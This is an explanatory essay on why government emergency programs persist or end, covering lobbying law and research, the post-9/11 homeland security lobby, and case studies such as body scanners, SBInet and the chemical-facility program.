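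A century later, Butkiewicz and Solcan compared the number of banks that suspended business each month before and after the farm lending began. After accounting for wheat prices, business activity, the season and differences between states, they estimated that the lending had reduced suspensions by 24 percent. They could not find monthly lending figures for each state during the main lending period, so they could not test whether banks recovered faster where the corporation lent more. Other changes in late 1921 could explain part of the drop, including the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's interest rate cuts between May and November. The officials had an interest in claiming success, but they were probably at least partly right.

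The Patriot missile is a less reassuring example, because it shows that an agency can control the evidence without falsifying anything if it decides what to measure. After the Gulf War of 1991, the US Army claimed that Patriots had stopped most of the Iraqi Scud missiles they engaged, and later lowered its estimates. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. Some of the other Patriots may also have succeeded, but the Army had not collected the data needed to tell.

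### How do agencies lobby under a law against lobbying?

American law limits how an agency can spend public money to defend itself. A 1919 law, now 18 U.S.C. 1913, forbids officials to spend appropriated money on letters, advertisements or other means of influencing legislators, unless Congress has expressly authorized it. Officials may still answer a legislator's request, and ask Congress through official channels for the laws or money they think they need. In 1989 the Justice Department interpreted the ban narrowly, as aimed mainly at large publicly funded campaigns that urge citizens to pressure Congress. The government does not appear to have prosecuted anyone under the law before 2002, when Congress replaced its criminal penalties with civil ones.

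The exceptions cover much of what an agency needs. Its officials can defend a program in testimony and ask for more money in the annual budget request. They can also choose what to cut first. In 1969 George Hartzog, the director of the National Park Service, responded to budget cuts by closing popular sites, including the Washington Monument, for two days a week. Visitors complained to Congress, which restored the money. People in Washington still call this the Washington Monument strategy. An agency could protect an obscure emergency program by offering to cut something popular instead.

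Outside allies can run campaigns that officials can't. Veterans of the wartime air forces founded the Air Force Association in 1946, a year before the Air Force became a separate service, and the association could argue for air power without spending public money.

In 1982, after the Senate voted to buy Boeing 747s instead of Lockheed's C-5B transport aircraft, Air Force officials and Lockheed planned together which House members to approach and who should approach them. The House chose the C-5B. The General Accounting Office concluded that the officials had improperly spent public money to help Lockheed lobby.

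### What do former officials sell?

In 1969 Senator William Proxmire reported that the 100 largest military contractors employed 2,072 retired officers ranked colonel, Navy captain or higher. This count can't show whether contractors hired them for their knowledge of weapons or for their friends at the Pentagon.

LaPira and Thomas (2014), in *Revolving door lobbyists and interest representation*, tried to determine whether lobbyists sell knowledge of a subject or access. They reasoned that a lobbyist who sold knowledge would have clients from similar industries, while one who sold access could serve anyone. They linked the career histories of about 1,600 registered lobbyists to nearly 50,000 lobbying reports. Former members of Congress had no more varied clients than lobbyists who had never worked in government. Former congressional staff who had risen through the ranks did have more varied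 clients, and LaPira and Thomas infer that these former staff sell access.

The inference is indirect, because someone who knows how a spending bill moves through committee could sell that knowledge to both a shipbuilder and a hospital without asking anyone for a favor. But other evidence also suggests that connections matter. *The Market for Political Influence* cites a 2012 study by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, which found that former officials earn a premium as lobbyists and lose it when the politicians they know leave office. Knowledge of procedure would not lose its value so suddenly. If the premium comes from connections, a contractor defending a program might do better to hire a recent aide to the current committee chair than a famous retired general.

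### Why lobby someone who already agrees?

Researchers since the 1960s have found that lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already support them rather than on changing minds. Campaign contributions also look too small to buy much. One careful analysis found that farm groups won votes during the 1985 farm bill debate with only about $180 in extra contributions.

Hall and Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly provide legislators with free labor. Legislators care about many issues and have too few staff to work on all of them. A lobbyist who specializes in one issue can supply research, draft amendments, write speeches and count likely votes. This help lets a legislator do more about an issue she already cares about, without changing her opinion on it.

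Suppose a representative with a protective-equipment plant in her district has 100 staff hours a month and spends 20 of them defending the program. A lobbyist writes a speech that would have taken her staff 10 hours. If she divides the saved time as she divides the rest, she spends 2 of those hours on the program. A colleague who already spends 60 of 100 hours on the program would spend 6 of the 10, so the lobbyist gains more by helping the stronger ally. Helping a committee chair may do even more for the program, because an hour of a chair's work achieves more.

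Hall and Deardorff think most of lobbyists' help resembles a matching grant, because a legislator's staff have to put in time to use it. Suppose a lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour the legislator's office spends on the program. Each staff hour then yields two hours of work on the program, but still only one on any other issue. The legislator might raise her office's time on the program from 20 hours to 30, so that it gets 60 hours of work in total, and cut the time for her other issues from 80 hours to 70. How far she shifts depends on how willing she is to neglect those issues. Nobody has bribed her or changed her mind, and she can truthfully say that lobbyists only gave her information. Her other constituents have still lost 10 hours of her office's time to a group that could afford a lobbyist.

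Lobbyists try to win over legislators with weak opinions when a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Hall and Deardorff expect this to be fairly uncommon, because legislators settle so much in committee or in private.

Hall and Miler extend the idea to legislators who challenge agency decisions. Such challenges take time and expertise that legislators often lack, and lobbyists can provide both. A supplier can therefore help legislators challenge its own agency if officials no longer want the program. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), a later theoretical paper, finds that legislators sometimes act in ways meant to attract lobbyists' help.

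### Does lobbying decide what survives?

Hall and Deardorff explain whom lobbyists help, but not how often the help succeeds. Famous cases are a poor guide, because journalists rarely write about lobbyists who achieve nothing. To find more typical cases, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for clinical social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and identified 2,221 advocates. They grouped the advocates into 214 sides by the outcome each wanted, and checked about four years later which sides had got it.

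Government officials made up 41 percent of the advocates. Most of them were legislators, but executive agencies were major participants on 56 of the 98 issues, so the 1919 law evidently still lets agencies take part often. More than 70 percent of the issues had no television news coverage, which would make it even harder for the people who pay for a program to organize against it.

Policy changed on 41 percent of the issues within four years. Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. A side's money predicted its success only weakly. One reason is that wealthy organizations often oppose each other, as when a citizen group fighting one industry finds an ally in a competing industry. Another possible reason is that existing policy already includes what wealthy groups won in earlier years, so they may only need to keep it.

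The telephone tax was one of the 98 issues. Nearly 100 groups supported repeal, nobody organized to oppose it, and the government had a budget surplus when the campaign began. Repeal still failed after the economy weakened and Congress lost interest in tax cuts that were not part of the president's plans.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that defenders can easily redefine a threat, because Baumgartner and colleagues rarely saw anyone succeed in recasting an issue. Lobbyists who keep changing their arguments lose credibility with legislators' staff, and reporters are wary of spin. A large shock can make new arguments acceptable, as the attacks of September 11, 2001, did for many groups. The War Finance Corporation's move into farm lending also followed a shock, the collapse in farm prices.

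Money may still matter in ways the study could not detect. The sample included only issues that a lobbyist was working on, so it would leave out programs so well protected that nobody challenged them, as well as the complaints of people with no lobbyist. The organizations that named the issues were wealthier than the other participants, which suggests that money affects which issues are debated in Washington, even if it does not reliably decide who wins.

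### Who has to win the vote?

The advantage of existing policy helps a program only if the program continues when Congress does nothing. Suppose a bill needs approval from two committees, both chambers and the president. The program's defenders and opponents are equally strong, so either side's bill would have an 80 percent chance at each of the five steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all five is

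0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Opponents of a permanent program have to pass a bill to end it, so the program has a 67 percent chance of surviving. A sunset clause lowers that chance to 33 percent, because the program's defenders then have to pass a bill to renew it, and another bill at each further sunset date.

An end date also makes the program harder to defend. Lobbyists may be able to block a repeal bill in committee by quietly helping a few allies, but renewal may require a majority in a public vote. If the result is in doubt, they have to persuade undecided legislators, whom Hall and Deardorff say lobbyists usually leave alone.

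Defenders can recover some of the advantage by attaching the renewal to a large spending bill that legislators are reluctant to reject. They can also ask for several short extensions, each easier to grant than a permanent program. Short extensions kept the War Finance Corporation's farm lending going for two and a half years past its first deadline, but each one required a new decision, and the lending ended when the last one ran out.

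If a contract renews automatically, an official who wants to end it has to act before the deadline and justify the disruption. If it ends on a fixed date, the supplier has to persuade the agency to sign again. A supplier therefore has good reason to ask for automatic renewal during the emergency, when officials are in a hurry and few are thinking about how the contract will end.

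## Who organized around homeland security after 9/11, and which programs lasted?

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, fourteen months after the September 11 attacks. That winter, Government Executive's *Homeland security becomes a target for lobbyists* put the department's size at nearly $37 billion a year and 170,000 employees from 22 agencies. Most of those employees already worked for the government as customs inspectors, Coast Guard crews or disaster planners, so the totals overstate how much the government grew because of the attacks. But for a firm selling cameras or software, a single department with a new mission and an urgent deadline was a better customer than 22 separate agencies.

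The Department of Homeland Security's contract spending rose from $3.4 billion in fiscal 2003 to $12.2 billion in fiscal 2007, or nearly 40 percent of its budget, according to Government Executive's *House panel probes failed Homeland Security contracts* (2008). That is an average increase of about 38 percent a year, although the department was open for only seven months of fiscal 2003. The Government Accountability Office's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* reports about $28.4 billion for fiscal 2025. Growth since 2007 has averaged only about 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, but contract spending never returned to its fiscal 2003 level.

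The department as a whole has grown too. The administration requested $118.39 billion for fiscal 2027, and the department has roughly 272,000 civilian and military personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. Inflation accounts for roughly $30 billion of the increase since 2002. Much of the recent growth has paid for immigration enforcement, a separate political issue, so the total is weak evidence of whether the programs that followed September 11 lasted.

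Some early suppliers faced no competition because the Department of Homeland Security was buying in a hurry. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress in 2008 that the department had awarded about 40 percent of its contracts without competition in fiscal 2006. A year later the share was 20 percent. The drop suggests that haste and inexperience explain at least some of the early awards, because suppliers that had captured the department would be expected to keep their advantage.

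### Who came to Washington first?

The groups that lobbied over the new department in 2002 wanted different things. The American Association of Port Authorities, which represented 85 ports, wanted federal money for port security. It put its members' needs at $2.2 billion, of which they had received about $92 million. Senator Ernest Hollings proposed to fund port security with a fee on cargo and passengers that could have raised $700 million a year. The ports joined the National Association of Manufacturers in opposing the fee, and Congress dropped it. The ports and shippers wanted the protection but preferred that taxpayers in general pay for it, which is a case of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

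Unisys, a computer company, led a team of more than 30 firms that won a contract to build information systems for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in 2001 to screen airline passengers. The contract could run for seven years and reach $1 billion. The Unisys manager in charge met the agency's chief information officer every Friday, and he told Government Executive that "we have to invent the processes as we go along." A supplier in that position learns things about the agency that the agency's own staff may not know, which makes the supplier costly to replace.

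A lobby's budget did not predict its success. The American Federation of Government Employees represented 600,000 workers and had $36 million a year, yet it got almost none of the job protections it sought for staff moving to the Department of Homeland Security. The ports' association defeated the cargo fee on a budget of $1.8 million. Olson's theory predicts roughly this pattern, although the ports also had rich allies and the union faced a hostile president.

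People who organize because of a crisis do not always defend the government's response to it. Families of September 11, a group of about 1,200 relatives of people killed in the attacks, had no contracts at stake. It persuaded the White House to accept an independent commission on the government's failures before the attacks, and that commission later became an important critic of how Congress distributed security grants.

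### Did the lobby create the programs, or the programs the lobby?

The political scientist Tim LaPira argues that in homeland security, the government mostly created programs first and interest groups lobbied on them afterward. This reverses the simplest public-choice account, in which groups press for a program and the government then supplies it. LaPira used lobbying disclosure reports, which American law requires from organizations that spend more than a modest sum on lobbying, to find 1,782 groups that had lobbied on homeland security through 2008. He sorted them by when they first established themselves in Washington.

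- **Long-term groups** had registered to lobby before 1998.
- **Short-term groups** had first hired a lobbyist or opened a Washington office between 1999 and 2001.
- **Simultaneous groups** arrived after the attacks, specifically to lobby on homeland security.

The established groups took up homeland security for a while and then went back to their old subjects, but the groups that had come to Washington for homeland security stayed. An editorial summary above LaPira's own account of the study calls the new interests "short term", which seems to contradict this. Most likely, his label for groups that arrived shortly before the attacks was misread as a claim about how long the newcomers stayed.

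The Scholars Strategy Network's researcher profile, *Tim M. LaPira*, describes the newcomers as corporate interests seeking contracts, larger programs and influence over the department and its committees. This is close to what public choice theorists would predict, except that the lobby formed after the programs did. A firm with no interest in security in 2000 might have won a contract in 2003 and then hired a lobbyist to keep it.

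A larger body of evidence also suggests that government activity attracts lobbyists. Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues (2009), in *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying*, compared lobbying reports on 56 subjects with the number of congressional hearings on each, in half-year periods from 1996 to 2003. More hearings on a subject were associated with more lobbyists, and hearings mattered more than federal spending did. They suggest this is because lobbying is risky. Members introduce more than eight thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and only about four hundred become law. A group that spends money on an issue nobody else is working on will probably waste it, whereas a hearing is a sign that legislators may act.

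In an earlier round of that research, covering 1996 to 2000, each additional hearing on a subject in a year was associated with about two more reports from hired lobbyists, after accounting for the lobbying the subject already attracted. Another $10 billion of federal spending was associated with less than one additional report. The number of firms in the relevant industry made no reliable difference. These estimates come from only 21 subjects. Lobbyists also ask for hearings, so some of the association probably reflects lobbying that led to hearings.

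September 11 is a cleaner test because lobbyists did not cause the attacks, though they may have influenced which measures Congress chose afterward. In 2001, firms were already selling scanners and border cameras, and chemical companies were trying to keep the Environmental Protection Agency out of their plants. When the attacks created demand for security, existing interests had proposals ready, much as Higgs describes for the farm lobbies in 1933.

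May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009), in *Widespread Policy Disruption and Interest Mobilization*, found much less change than one might expect from LaPira's newcomers. They studied eight policy areas that the attacks disrupted. Each had a policy subsystem, made up of the legislators, officials and organized groups who regularly deal with one subject. In theory, uncertainty and confused jurisdictions would bring in new participants and send existing ones into one another's policy areas, but the researchers found limited evidence of either. They argue that policymakers wanted to reduce the uncertainty, so they called on the interests best able to help them write and carry out policy, and these were usually the ones they already knew. Their companion article, *Widespread Policy Disruption* (2009), looked at federal agencies over 25 years and again found smaller effects than such a large reorganization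 might have produced.

The two sets of findings are compatible because LaPira counted groups that lobbied under the new heading of homeland security, while May and colleagues asked who took part in older fields. A maker of explosives detectors could open a Washington office without displacing anyone from food safety or flood control. LaPira also found that established groups returned to their usual issues, which is consistent with stable subsystems.

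The homeland security heading is a weak guide to what a group wants. In filings for 2025 and 2026, congress.wiki's *Issue Code*, a page that collects lobbying reports on homeland security, lists a drone manufacturer, a company seeking detention contracts and Sister Cities International, which promotes friendship between towns. None of these interests clearly grew out of the response to September 11. LaPira's data also end in 2008, so "stayed" means only that a group remained for a few years. A count of registered groups can't show whether their programs survived, so one has to follow individual programs to find out.

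### Airport body scanners

A body scanner shows what a passenger is carrying under clothing, including plastics and explosives that a metal detector would miss. Customs officers used early versions to look for drugs before 2001. The TSA began testing them on airline passengers in 2007, but the machines showed people's naked bodies, and in June 2009 the House voted 310 to 118 to forbid using the scanners as the main method of screening. The Senate never took up the measure.

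On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. The TSA then had 40 scanners at 19 airports. Within months it raised the number it planned to deploy from 878 to 1,800. A Gallup poll in January 2010 found that 78 percent of Americans approved of the machines.

Michael Chertoff, Secretary of Homeland Security from 2005 to early 2009, called for more scanners in a series of interviews after the attempted bombing. Rapiscan Systems, one of the TSA's two scanner suppliers, was a client of his consulting firm, the Chertoff Group. The Washington Post reported the connection within days, and critics accused Chertoff of using the trust he had earned in office to sell a client's product. Chertoff answered that he had supported the technology while he was secretary.

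The timing partly supports him. His department bought its first few scanners from Rapiscan in 2005, before he had a consulting firm, and the TSA ordered 150 of the company's machines, for about $25 million, before the attempted bombing. The interviews can't explain those purchases, though they may have encouraged later ones. Both suppliers also spent more on lobbying. According to USA Today, Rapiscan had spent $271,500 by November 2010, compared with $80,000 in 2005. L-3 Communications, the other supplier, had spent $4.3 million, compared with $2.1 million, but it was a large military contractor and much of that money probably had nothing to do with airports.

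The scanners' opponents had some success. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the TSA, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency should have sought public comment before it made scanning routine. The court let scanning continue in the meantime. In 2012 Congress set a deadline for the scanners to use software that shows a generic outline of a person instead of an image of the passenger's body. L-3 could supply the software for its machines, but Rapiscan could not meet the deadline. In January 2013 the TSA ended Rapiscan's software contract, and the company had to remove its remaining 174 scanners at its own expense.

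The loss of Rapiscan changed very little for passengers, who still raised their arms in L-3's machines. Leidos bought L-3's scanner business in 2020. Rapiscan had more lobbyists than before and a former secretary's firm on its side, but its scanners were still removed from checkpoints. It got no help from L-3, which had no reason to give any and stood to gain from the removal.

Public fear best explains why scanners spread, since the House had voted heavily against them six months before the attempted bombing. Inertia better explains why they remain. The TSA has bought the machines, trained its staff and arranged its checkpoints around them, and an official who removed them would be blamed if a bomb later got through. Their security value is hard to establish. The GAO told Congress in 2010 that it was unclear whether a scanner would have detected Abdulmutallab's explosives. In 2015 news organizations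 reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including its staff, so they don't show how much the scanners contributed.

### Was the security worth its price?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart made the best-known economic case against this spending. In a 2011 article on body scanners they asked how often terrorists would have to attack for the machines to pay for themselves. The answer depends on three quantities:

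attacks per year needed = C / (L × R)

Mueller and Stewart estimate that the scanners cost $1.2 billion a year (C), that a successful attack would cause a loss of between $2 billion and $50 billion (L), and that the scanners remove between 5 and 10 percent of the risk (R). The reduction is small because intelligence agencies or other passengers might also stop a bomber, or he might fail through incompetence.

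At the midpoints of both ranges, a loss of $26 billion and a reduction of 7.5 percent, the scanners would break even at about 0.6 attacks a year, counting only attacks from American airports that would otherwise have succeeded. The break-even rate is about one attack every four years under the assumptions most favorable to the scanners and 12 a year under the least favorable. Far fewer attempts than that took place, although supporters can reply that the scanners deterred some.

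In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart applied the same method to all of homeland security. They estimated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more than before 9/11, and assumed that this removed 45 percent of the risk. If a typical attack were like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010 and would cost about $100 million, the extra spending would be worthwhile only if at least 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day, would happen without it.

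The break-even rate depends heavily on the size of the attack. For a $200 billion attack, near the higher estimates for September 11, it is just under one a year. For a $5 trillion nuclear explosion, it would be about one every thirty years, if the spending actually removed 45 percent of that risk. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack is extremely unlikely. Someone who thinks it is merely unlikely could accept their method and still support much of the spending, but body scanners would be hard to justify that way.

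The National Emergency Management Association, which represents the top emergency official in each state, defends the grants to states and cities in *Homeland Security Grant Return on Investment* (2018). It argues that the grants built capabilities that most Americans can now reach within a few hours, and notes that the country has not suffered another attack on the scale of September 11. The lack of such an attack is weak evidence, since there might not have been one even if the grants had done nothing. The argument about capabilities is stronger. A rescue team trained for a bombing can also work after a tornado, and Mueller and Stewart's calculation leaves out that benefit because it counts only losses from terrorism.

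The response to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing is the best example for defenders of the federal grants. Three people died at the scene and more than 260 were injured, but everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Boston's police commissioner, Edward Davis, credited exercises that the grants had paid for. The case shows that the grants paid for training that responders used, but it is hard to say how many lives they saved, because the city also has several major trauma hospitals and medical staff were already waiting at the finish line.

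### Grants to states and cities

The two main grant programs are the State Homeland Security Program, which gives money to every state, and the Urban Area Security Initiative, which gives it to large cities that the Department of Homeland Security considers at high risk. Both took shape within two years of the attacks, when a recession had left states and cities short of money. Governors, mayors, fire chiefs and sheriffs wanted a share of a promised $3.5 billion.

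NEMA was useful to all of them. In 2002 it had fewer than six employees and a budget below $500,000, but Government Executive observed that emergency managers could argue for other agencies' needs as honest brokers because they needed little money themselves. This made NEMA an unusual lobby by Olson's standards. Its members were public officials who already had access to governors and legislators and could defend the grants as part of their jobs.

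Congress designed the state program in a way that favored its survival. The USA PATRIOT Act guaranteed every state at least 0.75 percent of the money. Across fifty states, 37.5 percent of the total was therefore divided equally before anyone considered population or risk, and Wyoming received several times as much per person as New York. This gave every senator funding to protect, including senators from states that terrorists were unlikely to attack.

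In 2004, the 9/11 Commission, which Families of September 11 had campaigned for, recommended that Congress distribute homeland security grants according to risk and warned that they should not become "a program for general revenue sharing". Congress compromised in 2007 by scheduling a reduction of each state's guaranteed share to 0.35 percent by 2012, which took money from small states but kept all of them in the program.

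Then Congress cut the budget. The state program's funding fell from about $1.7 billion in fiscal 2004 to $842 million in 2010 and $294 million in 2012, as a new Republican majority in the House pressed for lower spending. The number of cities in the urban program fell from 64 to 31 in a single year. Legislators who wanted to reduce the deficit prevailed even though the programs had a constituency in every congressional district. Neither an attack nor strong public demand interrupted the cuts.

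Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma published the sharpest criticism of the urban grants in December 2012. He listed purchases that were hard to connect to terrorism, including an underwater robot for Columbus, Ohio, and fees for a San Diego security conference where actors dressed as zombies took part in a demonstration. The GAO had repeatedly found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which administers the grants, could not show how much the money had improved preparedness. The Obama administration meanwhile proposed merging several grants into a single, more competitive program. Mayors and firefighters' groups opposed the merger, and Congress kept the programs separate.

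Spending later partly recovered. In fiscal 2023 the state program distributed $415 million and the urban program $615 million, and the number of cities had risen to 40. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to move grant money away from states that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, and the states sued to keep it. The Security Industry Association, whose members sell cameras, alarms and access systems, reported lobbying for the grants in 2025 or 2026, according to congress.wiki.

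Lobbying best explains why the grants stayed separate, because their defenders opposed a specific plan to merge them and won. It does not explain the grants' size, since supporters in every state could prevent abolition but could not stop Congress from cutting the state program by more than 80 percent in eight years. The grants probably also survived partly because the equipment and training are useful in ordinary disasters, but nobody has measured that benefit well enough to tell how much funding it justifies.

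### The SBInet border system

SBInet was a plan to watch the border with Mexico using towers with cameras and radar, linked to a common map for Border Patrol agents. The government had been building camera systems along the border since the late 1990s, with poor results. After September 11, officials presented border surveillance partly as a defense against terrorists. In September 2006, the Department of Homeland Security chose Boeing to design and build the new system.

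The department gave Boeing unusually broad authority. Before the award, Deputy Secretary Michael Jackson had invited companies to tell the department how to do its business, and Boeing was to both propose and install the technology. Like Unisys at the TSA, Boeing should therefore have been hard to replace.

Boeing began with a 28-mile stretch of Arizona. The department expected the system in June 2007 but did not accept it until February 2008, after problems including cameras and radar that did not work properly together. The GAO criticized the project's cost, schedule and testing in a series of reports, and the House held hearings on it. Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security and a former governor of Arizona, froze most of the spending in March 2010 and cancelled the program in January 2011. By then it had cost about $1 billion and covered 53 miles of the almost 2,000-mile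 border.

Boeing had one of the largest lobbying operations in Washington, but it had little reason to use it to defend SBInet. The project's billion dollars over roughly five years came to about $200 million a year, and Boeing's revenue in 2010 was more than $64 billion. Boeing also sold aircraft, satellites and missiles to the same government, and a public fight over a failing project might have harmed those sales. In Olson's terms, that risk made a campaign less worthwhile. A small company that depended on SBInet would have had fewer allies but would have fought harder.

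SBInet's failures were also easy to see. A Border Patrol agent knows whether a camera works, while it can be hard to tell whether a warehouse of masks is needed. The agency was a poor ally for its supplier because its officers wanted surveillance of the border and SBInet was giving them little of it.

The Department of Homeland Security replaced SBInet with border surveillance technology from other firms. Napolitano announced a cheaper plan for Arizona on the day she cancelled SBInet, and in 2014 the department gave a $145 million contract for fixed towers to the American subsidiary of Elbit, an Israeli military company. In 2020 it adopted towers from Anduril, a newer American firm whose software detects people and vehicles without an operator watching the screen. In 2025 Congress provided about $6.2 billion for border technology. The SBInet rollback ended a program and removed a supplier,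 but border surveillance ended up larger than before.

In a similar but larger case, the department claimed that ending contracts in 2025 could save more than $10.5 billion. The news site MeriTalk reported in September 2026 that, according to the GAO, about 95 percent of that sum came from 30 contracts for information technology that the department still needed. In fiscal 2025 the department spent more than $1.7 billion on the same needs through other contracts. Counting cancelled contracts would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the department had stopped doing.

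SBInet ended mainly because it did not improve security enough to justify its price. Border surveillance continued because there was still demand for border control. Voters were by then mostly concerned about migration and drugs, which were only loosely connected to September 11. Lobbying may have influenced which firms got the later contracts, but so many legislators were demanding more surveillance that suppliers did not have to persuade Congress to continue the work.

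### The chemical-facility program

Many chemical plants store substances that could kill many people nearby if someone released them deliberately. After September 11, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey proposed a bill to let the Environmental Protection Agency require thousands of plants to study and reduce their vulnerabilities. The American Chemistry Council, whose members accounted for 95 percent of American chemical production, organized against the bill along with the American Petroleum Institute and the American Farm Bureau Federation. The council preferred voluntary measures, but if there had to be a regulator, it wanted the Department of Homeland Security.

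Corzine's bill passed its Senate committee unanimously, but Congress left it out of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. In 2006 Congress adopted a version the industry found easier to accept. It made the department the regulator. The department could set security standards for plants but could not reject a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure. The law was set to expire after three years.

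The program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, started badly. More than four years after it began, a leaked internal memorandum showed that officials had not approved a single plant's security plan. In April 2013 a fertilizer depot exploded in the town of West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The depot's owner had never told the department about the large quantity of ammonium nitrate there, so inspectors did not know they should examine the site.

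Congress nevertheless kept renewing the program, first year by year in spending bills and then for longer periods under a 2014 law. The backlog cleared, and the program eventually covered about 3,200 high-risk plants. By then the industry, which had resisted federal regulation, was defending it. In 2002 the American Chemistry Council had asked for voluntary measures, but when the Trump administration proposed in 2020 to replace the mandatory program with them, the council opposed the change.

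Coate and Morris's model helps explain this reversal. Plants had already paid for fences, cameras and security plans, and much of that money would be wasted if the rules disappeared. Large companies that had complied did not want competitors to save money by doing less. The program also let employers have workers' names checked against the government's list of suspected terrorists, a service they could not buy. Companies also preferred a single federal regulator to different rules in each state. Makers of explosives, however, wanted an exemption, arguing that another federal agency already regulated them.

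In 2023, the program met the conditions that public choice theorists suggest should keep a program safe: a well-organized industry behind it, sunk investment, an agency that valued the work, and no large organized opponent. The House voted 409 to 1 on July 25 to extend it. With the authority about to expire, Senate leaders tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, and he wanted Congress to deal with duplication among federal programs first. The program lapsed at the end of that week, and two years later Congress had still not restored it.

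Paul's objection blocked the quick procedure for passing the renewal, but Senate leaders could still have saved the program by scheduling debate and an ordinary vote. They would almost certainly have won that vote, though it would have taken days of floor time they wanted for other business. The industry's support was broad but apparently not strong enough to make the vote a priority. Most members could vote for renewal without political risk, and few voters would notice if it failed. In 2020, a three-year extension had passed by the same quick procedure because nobody objected.

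Inertia therefore best explains the lapse, because the sunset clause ended the program unless Congress renewed it. Some of the surveillance powers Congress passed after the attacks ended the same way. Fear had also faded, since nobody had carried out the kind of attack on an American chemical plant that the program was meant to prevent. If the program had been permanent, Paul would have needed majorities in both chambers to end it, and the House vote suggests he would have found almost no support there.

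It is still unclear how much the program improved security, partly because the agency that ran it, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lost its means of checking when the program lapsed. The agency reported that more than a third of its inspections had found at least one gap in a plant's security. Those gaps might never have led to a successful attack, and the agency had an interest in reporting that its work was needed. Since 2023, plants may have kept their guards and cameras or begun to spend less on them. The agency can still advise plants that ask, but it can no longer require them to admit inspectors.

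## How often do protected programs end, and what ends them?

The chemical-facility program ended despite having almost everything that should have kept it safe, but one case can't show how often protected programs end, and neither can the famous survivors. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Eric Patashnik said that people believe programs are immortal because they think of Social Security and the interstate highways and don't see the ones that ended. To avoid this mistake, a researcher has to list agencies or programs when they begin and follow all of them.

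### Why do the death rates differ so much?

The best-known evidence that agencies rarely die comes from Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the organizations inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Kaufman counted an organization as alive if it remained a distinct body of people, even if its name or duties changed. Of the 175 organizations he found in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973 and 27, or about 15 percent, had died.

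Lewis (2002) found a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. He used the government's official directory, including its appendix of defunct agencies, to list 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also reported 59 percent, but Lewis's article prints 62 percent.

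Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, and about 3.8 percent of them ended in an average year. If that rate stayed constant, about 86 percent of a group of agencies would end within fifty years, compared with 15 percent of Kaufman's. Lewis's higher rate is therefore not the result of a longer observation period.

Much of the difference probably comes from how Kaufman chose his sample. Suppose a government has 100 agencies in 1923 and creates 80 more over the next fifty years. In that time it closes 15 of the original agencies and 40 of the new ones. Comparing the lists for 1923 and 1973 would show only 15 closures, because the 40 new agencies that closed appear on neither list. A study that followed the new agencies from the start would find that half of them ended.

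Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be more vulnerable to termination. Lewis cites earlier research suggesting that regulators inside a department have a friendlier environment than independent commissions.

The two men also defined death differently. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In the second case, many of the staff and some of the work could carry on. In the mid-1990s, Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with its staff and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service, but most of that agency's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Both count as deaths, but only the first greatly reduced what the government did. Lewis acknowledges that the government rarely gives up an activity once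 a law has authorized it, so the share of functions that ended must be well below 59 percent.

### Which agencies and programs are most at risk?

Lewis found that agencies were most likely to end when their political opponents took power. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. If one party created the agency while in full control and the other party later took full control, the risk more than tripled.

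Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. But agencies with their own line in the federal budget, which Lewis used as a sign of size, were not reliably safer than those without one. If a constituency's strength depended mainly on how much money it stood to lose, a budget line should have made more difference. It is a crude measure, though, because it doesn't show whether the money goes to a few suppliers or millions of pensioners.

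Congress can end a program without closing the agency that runs it. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked all 2,059 federal domestic programs enacted between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often restructured or ended them. According to Good Authority's *The Policy Consequences of the 2010 Election*, the chance that Congress would end a program doubled when the party that had enacted it lost 10 percent of its seats, and fell by 80 percent when that party gained 10 percent.

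Patashnik, citing the same research, puts the chance that a program will end or change substantially at 4 to 5 percent a year during its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two fifths of programs would do so in that time. Pierson and Patashnik would expect programs to be weakest in these early years, because their beneficiaries have had little time to organize.

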